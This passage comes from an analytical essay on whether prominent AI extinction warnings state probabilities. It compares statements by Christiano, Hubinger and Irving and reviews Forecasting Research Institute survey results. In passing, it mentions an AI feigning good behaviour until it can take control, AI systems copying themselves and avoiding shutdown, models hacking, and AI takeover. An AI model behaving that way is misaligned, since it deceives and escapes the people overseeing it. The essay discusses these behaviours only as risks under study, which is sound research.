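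Answers should also stay about the same when the question is asked differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023. The audience chose from bands while the researchers wrote in their own numbers, but the effect of this difference can't be isolated because the audience had also chosen to attend, the wording differed, and more than two years had passed. A cleaner test would randomly assign similar people to answer in percentages or in odds. If the typical answer fell from 5% in the percentage group to 1 in 10,000 in the odds group, policymakers would have little reason to trust either answer.

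Finally, it matters whether the people giving the estimates forecast well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that tournament forecasters who were better at predicting each other's answers gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes, but predicting other forecasters' answers is different from predicting events. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a more direct approach. In a project involving Tetlock, forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. Researchers can check the forecasts of smaller losses as events happen. A good record on those would be some reason to trust the forecasts of larger ones, though a weaker one if a dangerous AI could behave well until it was strong enough to take control.

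## Do prominent extinction warnings state a probability?

Among the best-known warnings about AI, those signed by many people give no probability of extinction, so readers have no forecast to test. Several warnings by individuals do state a probability. This section compares a hand-picked sample of warnings, which can show how such statements differ but not what share of all warnings include a number.

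### Three joint statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They gave no probability or date for either outcome.

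Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that the Noema essay responded to. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison suggests how much attention they wanted the danger to get, but the statement gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

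In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories listed concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to "potential human extinction".

This is the most drastic of the three demands, and it comes close to the head teacher's rule that nobody may go to the beach until drowning is impossible. But the signatories asked for a scientific consensus, which is less than proof, and they were also concerned about harms other than extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, defended the appeal as a request for adequate safety measures. He said that the technology had, according to its own developers, "a significant chance to cause human extinction". Russell thus added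 the premise about likelihood that the appeal leaves out, though he gave no number and relied on the developers' authority.

### Who said what in September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a widely noticed post about companies "gambling with our lives". He gave a date but no probability, writing that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*).

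The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him agreeing that AI "could kill all humans" and adding that he personally thought it was ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the current risk low, so his figure is mostly about systems that companies have yet to build.

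Coxon later told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in LaBossiere, 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Taken literally, this means there is a strong chance that such an outcome is possible. He probably meant that it was fairly likely, which would make him much more pessimistic than a colleague who said 10%, but his wording is ambiguous.

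Journalists soon mixed these statements up. Chen's headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same combination. Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) attributes Hubinger's ten-year period to the man who resigned. The change of date matters because a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is only about a 4% chance over the first four.

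Axios made the opposite change, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Hubinger had given a minimum probability, but a reader who saw only the Axios sentence would think he had said only that extinction was possible, since almost anything has a non-zero chance of happening. Critics who rely on news reports may therefore accuse people of possibilistic reasoning when those people gave a probability and the reporter left it out.

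### Christiano's words and numbers

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has described the same danger in both words and figures. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

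A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies that he expected the danger to grow, to nearly 6% a year in the second and third years. The words "meaningful risk" don't convey that. He explained that the numbers were his subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem was, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. The line summarising Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes "meaningful risk" without the figures.

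In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano called an AI takeover within three years a "high risk". A week later, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him to estimate the risk. He answered that it looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns Christiano's looser phrase into a point estimate. Someone who thinks in ratios could have used the same phrase for September's 4%, which is closer to 10% (two and a half times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). Christiano's estimate probably did rise, because Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month had helped change Christiano's view.

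He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and the risk of a takeover within that year at full speed is above 10%, then his answers imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives that soon. That fits his view, in Patel's summary, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

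"High risk" is much vaguer. It could mean the 15% over three years that he gave in September. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure more than three times as high for a scenario where AI companies take no proactive steps. The Toronto audience could not tell which he meant.

His advice to companies depends only partly on these odds. He told Patel that they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which Constantin says he expected to take at least several months. He argued that if a rival could steal the methods, a company that later slowed down for safety would lose its lead. Someone who thought a takeover much less likely could still accept that argument.

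### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for a pause in development now. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he doesn't say when the deaths would happen.

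Irving says he isn't claiming that his 50% figure is precise. He chose it to highlight that several of the most basic debates about AI's future remain unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them in time. But unresolved debates don't by themselves imply even odds of extinction. Treating each of Carlsmith's six premises as an open question, with a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, would give 1.6%. Irving's figure therefore has to rest on his judgement of what AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will have and how people will respond. He discusses these, so he is reasoning about likelihood, but the 50% summarises that judgement more than it measures expert disagreement.

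The table sets these warnings beside the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

| Warning | Likelihood | Outcome | Period | Action urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | "might", "risk" | Loss of control of civilisation | None | Pause of at least six months |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | "risk" | Extinction | None | Treat as a global priority |
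| Superintelligence appeal, October 2025 | "potential" | Several harms, including extinction | None | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | "would", if anyone builds it | Extinction | None | Worldwide halt |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "could", "a strong chance" | Extinction | End of the decade; "immediate future" | Slow down |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None in the words quoted above |
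| Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk"; 4% and 15% in a footnote | Irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | Stronger safety measures, slowing down if necessary |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None | Pause now |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "high risk"; about 10% | AI takeover | Three years; one year | Stop improving algorithms until security is better |

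One famous letter from the same month does not belong in the table. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). AI researchers use "misalignment" for a gap between an AI's goals and its makers' intentions, but the medallists meant a gap between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Their main argument is that machines producing true-or-false answers in bulk could damage the search for understanding (quoted in Gowers, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026).

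Other mathematicians did write about the threat to humanity. Five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, wrote to its president. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) quotes their "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means for "humanity and civilisation". The phrase doesn't indicate how likely the signatories think extinction is, because a person can be extremely concerned about a 1% chance or a 60% one.

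### Why groups leave the number out

None of the three joint statements in the table gives a probability. Four of the six warnings by individuals or pairs do, but two of those four are by Christiano. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because newspapers prefer to report warnings with numbers, so an individual's warning is more likely to become famous if it includes one.

Some people who signed warnings that state no probability have given their own estimates elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter. According to Axios, Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Musk's figure is around 20%. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities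 is "really just making a wild guess".

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement, said on its website that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could open up discussion and show how many experts shared those concerns. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details, and this reason for leaving out remedies applies equally well to probabilities.

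Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their average is about 17%, which none of them believes. All five could sign a sentence saying that the risk is at least 1%, but only three could sign one saying that it is at least 10%. A group could therefore publish a minimum without settling its disagreements. But readers might take the 1% for the group's best estimate, and the most worried member would then have signed a figure they think is fifty times too low.

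Compromise can also drive away the people with the most extreme views. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Irving worries instead that disputes over hard questions will divert people from urgent ones, and publishing a number makes such disputes more likely.

These are good reasons for a group to leave out a probability, but the omission limits what readers can conclude. A legislator who has read only the 2023 statement knows that many experts want action on extinction, and can reasonably infer that most of them don't think the chance is negligible. She can't work out whether a particular law is worthwhile, or whether the signatories would change their minds if the risk turned out to be one in a thousand. To do that, she needs their individual estimates and the reasoning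 behind them.

### What "serious possibility" conveys

Words like "meaningful", "strong" and "high" fall between a bare "could" and a falsely precise number. American intelligence officers used similar wording in 1951, when they judged whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. Their report concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a historian who helped write the report for the CIA, recalls a State Department official asking him what "serious possibility" meant. Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his own colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80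 to 80:20. They had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether the invasion was likely. People with very different estimates can sign the same statement about AI in much the same way.

Kent proposed tying a few phrases to ranges of probability. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events they could not assign odds to, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". By that rule, a speaker should say "AI could kill everyone" only if they can't estimate the likelihood at all.

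Later researchers found that an official list of definitions doesn't fix the problem. The UN's climate panel defines its probability words, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what the panel's sentences meant. Respondents typically gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, their answers moved closer to the official definitions. Christiano's footnote did something similar for "meaningful risk", but readers who skip footnotes would miss it.

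People also interpret probability words differently depending on the event described. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is more severe. Earlier research by Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues found that people take it to mean a lower probability when they think the event is rare. Extinction is unprecedented and as severe as an event can be, so one effect would raise the probability people infer and the other would lower it. Nobody can predict from these results how an audience will interpret "a strong chance that we could all die".

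The tone of a phrase can change people's decisions even when they agree on the probability it expresses. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun told some participants that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping, and told others that its success was "quite uncertain". Participants understood both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30%. Most who read the first description recommended the treatment, while most who read the second did not.

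Warnings about AI can likewise describe the same probability in different tones. Under the standard that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, any probability between 5% and 20% counts as "very unlikely". That would include Hubinger's 10% and the 15% that Christiano called a "meaningful risk". Neither description is false, because "very unlikely" describes only the probability, while "risk", as analysts use the word, also includes the size of the loss. In that sense, a 15% chance of permanently losing control is a very high risk. But a listener who hears "high risk" and concludes that a takeover is more likely than not has misread the speaker by treating a possible outcome as a probable one.

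### Probabilities in academic papers

Scholars who write about extinction from AI are much more willing to give numbers than the people who draft joint statements. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". The search returned 233 results, or 188 without duplicates, and they kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three reviewers then read each of these in full, and they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria.

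They found that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were "very widespread" in these papers. One paper suggests that using language models as agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another gives a 5% chance that someone will build human-level AI within a few years, and assumes that such a system would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Several cite a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

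That last figure is about when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it will kill anyone. Bareis and colleagues put both kinds of forecast under the same heading and don't report how many of the 81 papers contain either kind. Their finding is good evidence against the claim that scholars of AI risk ignore likelihood, but it doesn't show that most of them estimate the likelihood of extinction. A paper could carefully forecast when superintelligence will arrive and still move from "it could kill us" to "we must stop it" without estimating how likely it is to kill us.

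The review also doesn't cover the kind of warning that reaches the public. Its authors chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected more rigorous arguments in them, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search also predates the warnings of 2025 and 2026.

Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers seem objective and make the people who use them look like "experts" who can predict the future, in a way that a careful description admitting its limits would not. They also think that numbers make readers more likely to act. If someone writes that a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage, readers will feel that they ought to adopt it, even if the percentage is a guess. The reviewers also complain that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, institutions and politics that decide what companies can build.

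Mueller and Stewart criticised American officials for giving no probabilities, while Bareis and colleagues criticise scholars for giving too many. The two complaints are compatible, because an estimate helps readers only if they can see what it depends on. A paper that calculates a 0.05% risk without considering who will build the system, and under what pressures, omits much of what should determine the number. But the remedy is to include those factors in the estimate. Scenarios without numbers, which the reviewers prefer, can also mislead people, since a vivid story about a takeover may feel likely even without a percentage.

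The reviewers assert that numbers lend authority but do not test the claim. *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) offers some support for it. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people take a more precise figure as a sign that the speaker is more confident. On that evidence, 0.05% should impress readers more than "about 10%", which is recognizably a rough guess. These warnings can also get authority from other sources. Coxon gave no probability, but his post still reached an enormous audience, probably because he had just left one of the companies he was accusing.

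## Where superforecasters and AI experts disagree

If worried experts were reasoning from possibility alone, they should give a tiny probability when pressed for a number. If their estimates merely expressed alarm, those estimates should change little under different assumptions or after new evidence. A high estimate doesn't by itself show that someone hasn't confused the possible with the probable, because a person who has made that mistake will sincerely give a high estimate.

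The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run most of the studies that bear on this.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. It classed 89 as superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, and 80 as experts on AI and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. They could earn money by persuading others.

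The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant dates it rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other forecasters would say. It asked separately about extinction and global catastrophe, and research director Ezra Karger explains the distinction in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

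| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 times |
| Global catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 times |
| Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 times |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 times |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 times |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 times |

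The AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% by 2100 but at 1 in 5,000 by 2030, which is 150 times lower. If they were only voicing alarm, they would have had little reason to distinguish between the two dates. Superforecasters also distinguished between outcomes. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

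Another result fits the alarm theory better. Forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Some may have had good reasons to worry about all three, but each person's estimate for AI probably depends partly on how dangerous the world seems to them in general.

The teams' written explanations are mostly about likelihood. Forecasters with low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that finding and killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a method nobody had foreseen, and that it would need to succeed only once. The argument about remote communities counts against extinction much more than against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, which may partly explain why superforecasters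 considered extinction so much less likely.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This may reflect the format more than the arguments. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. By then, the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on their own notes.

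### If human-level AI arrives

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The first row gives the same people's forecasts without that assumption.

| Extinction caused by AI, or extinction given AGI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
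| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Both groups gave higher estimates of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters typically put the risk at 1%, and the experts' figure was six times as high. Without the assumption, it was nine times as high. Agreeing on when AGI will arrive would therefore narrow the ratio somewhat, but most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do and how people would respond.

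The comparison is a little rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, while the tournament question covered only extinction caused by AI. But superforecasters in the main tournament put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at only 1%, with AI the largest part of it, so other dangers can't explain much of the difference.

Superforecasters took the danger from AI seriously despite their low estimates. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, they gave the largest share to AI, as the experts did. They put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to nuclear risk, which would explain their choice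 without implying that they were confused about the odds.

Among the fifth of forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was only 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If people with this skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, these lower numbers deserve more weight. But that top fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters also scored better mainly by predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

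### Percentages and odds

The evidence that most undermines all these numbers comes from a survey of the public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

The change from percentages to odds may be only part of the explanation. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that a list of very unlikely events shown with the question could have lowered the odds answers. Someone who has just read the chance of being killed by lightning may choose a number of similar size. The reader proposed a cleaner experiment that would pair the percentage version with rare examples, such as lightning deaths, and the odds version with common ones, such as coin tosses and shared birthdays.

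Whichever explanation is right, a typical member of the public evidently has no stable probability of extinction for a survey to measure. Another reader thought many people want to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and choose 1% or one in a million depending on how the question is presented. Choosing a number this way is possibilistic reasoning, and public estimates of P(doom) probably reflect a good deal of it.

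Forecasters who work with probabilities may be less influenced by a question's format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The tournament offers some support for this, since superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, even when answering in percentages.

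But even a much smaller effect among experts could matter. If switching to odds lowered their answers by a factor of 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction would become about 1 in 33,000. Until somebody tests AI experts with both formats, their 3% is good evidence that they consider extinction more than a bare possibility, but weaker evidence of how likely they think it is.

### Eight weeks of argument

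In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and eleven who were worried about one, to try to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good and often give AI risk a high priority.

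The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics initially estimated a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The worried group went from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, which was more than 160-fold.

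The definition of catastrophe was unusually strict. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left many people alive in a growing economy would not count, although many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe. As a check, the institute also asked about a simpler event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median worried participant gave this a 32% chance before 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

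The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theory. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing.

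The institute calculated that one of its top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. Worried participants would learn most from progress in research on aligning AI with human goals, and sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or from AI systems caught seeking power. Economic growth and progress on many standard AI benchmarks would change neither side's views much. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers became more or less worried, which suggests that some of these beliefs are partly social.

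Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to tell who was right. The hacking by Anthropic's models in July 2026 falls short of what the METR question requires, though sceptics who wanted real demonstrations should take some notice of it. Axios compares recent incidents like this to the rogue agents people fear.

### Slow change or a new species

The two groups agreed on much that outsiders might expect them to dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction.

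The two groups disagreed most about speed. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics' timeline would give people four more centuries to notice and correct problems. Many sceptics still found their own risk forecasts for this century worryingly high.

The two groups compared AI with different past events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the arrival of humans on continent after continent, which often led to the extinction of large, less intelligent mammals. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has a suitable reference class for AI applies equally to both groups, because "things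 usually change slowly" is also a choice of reference class.

Readers of the project's summary disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics' refusal to change their minds. One thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade proven forecasters is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the historical record will always support the other side. The sceptics' refusal is a reason to have less confidence in the worried group's 20% estimate, but it would be a stronger reason if these forecasters had a record of predicting sudden changes.

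### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the predictions. Four of the questions were about AI progress. Three of them concerned language models' performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

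| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The same rapid improvement in AI produced all four results, so they are not independent. Together they are probably closer in strength to a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

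The same report gives reasons not to conclude that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on some other subjects. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Experts also predicted nearly twice as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both figures were far too high. People who study a technology may expect too much of it, though AI happened to progress faster than even the experts predicted.

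The institute also compared each person's accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. This undermines the hope Harford described of using short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range warnings to trust, at least with the questions available so far.

Results from a different group also give reason not to assume that worried people are bad forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Like the tournament experts, they had a reasonable grasp of how fast AI was improving, but that is only one part of estimating the risk of extinction.

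More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will declare by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so their answers cannot be compared directly with those of the 2022 AI experts.

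Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

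Superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did over the previous nine months. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where credit cards rank at seven and electricity at eight, the average rating among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. These forecasters are evidently responding to evidence about AI's abilities, but a survey about speed and importance can't show whether their views on extinction have changed.

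LEAP's ninth survey, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, covered global catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

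| AI causes a global catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI. For the typical expert, this was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

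These answers vary with the conditions, but that is a fairly easy test to pass. Someone with only a vague sense of dread could still see that faster progress should mean a higher number. The result would be more impressive if separate groups, each shown only one scenario, produced the same fivefold difference.

The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and covered benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. But the panel expected people's life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case. The experts who see more danger in rapid progress also see large benefits, and they don't raise every number when the scenario becomes more dramatic. This is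 some evidence that their forecasts reflect more than a general mood about AI.

The institute's summary of the June results gives superforecasters' median for a smaller disaster but not for the global catastrophe. They put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters no longer look generally more relaxed about AI than experts. The 70% figure doesn't show whether their estimate of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people has also risen, because someone can expect many accidents and still think that people would stop them from escalating.

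Combining the slow and rapid figures into one estimate requires a probability for each scenario. Even odds, ignoring anything in between, would give a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's survey asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The first published results described their answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But a forecaster could have answered 23% whether they were almost certain of that share or only thought it a decent guess. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the problem.

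### What AI researchers answer

Larger surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of tiny expert samples, but most ask simpler questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This shows that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but it measures opinion about policy rather than estimates of risk. A researcher could want a slowdown because she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, or because she puts it at 0.1% and also worries about jobs and cyberattacks.

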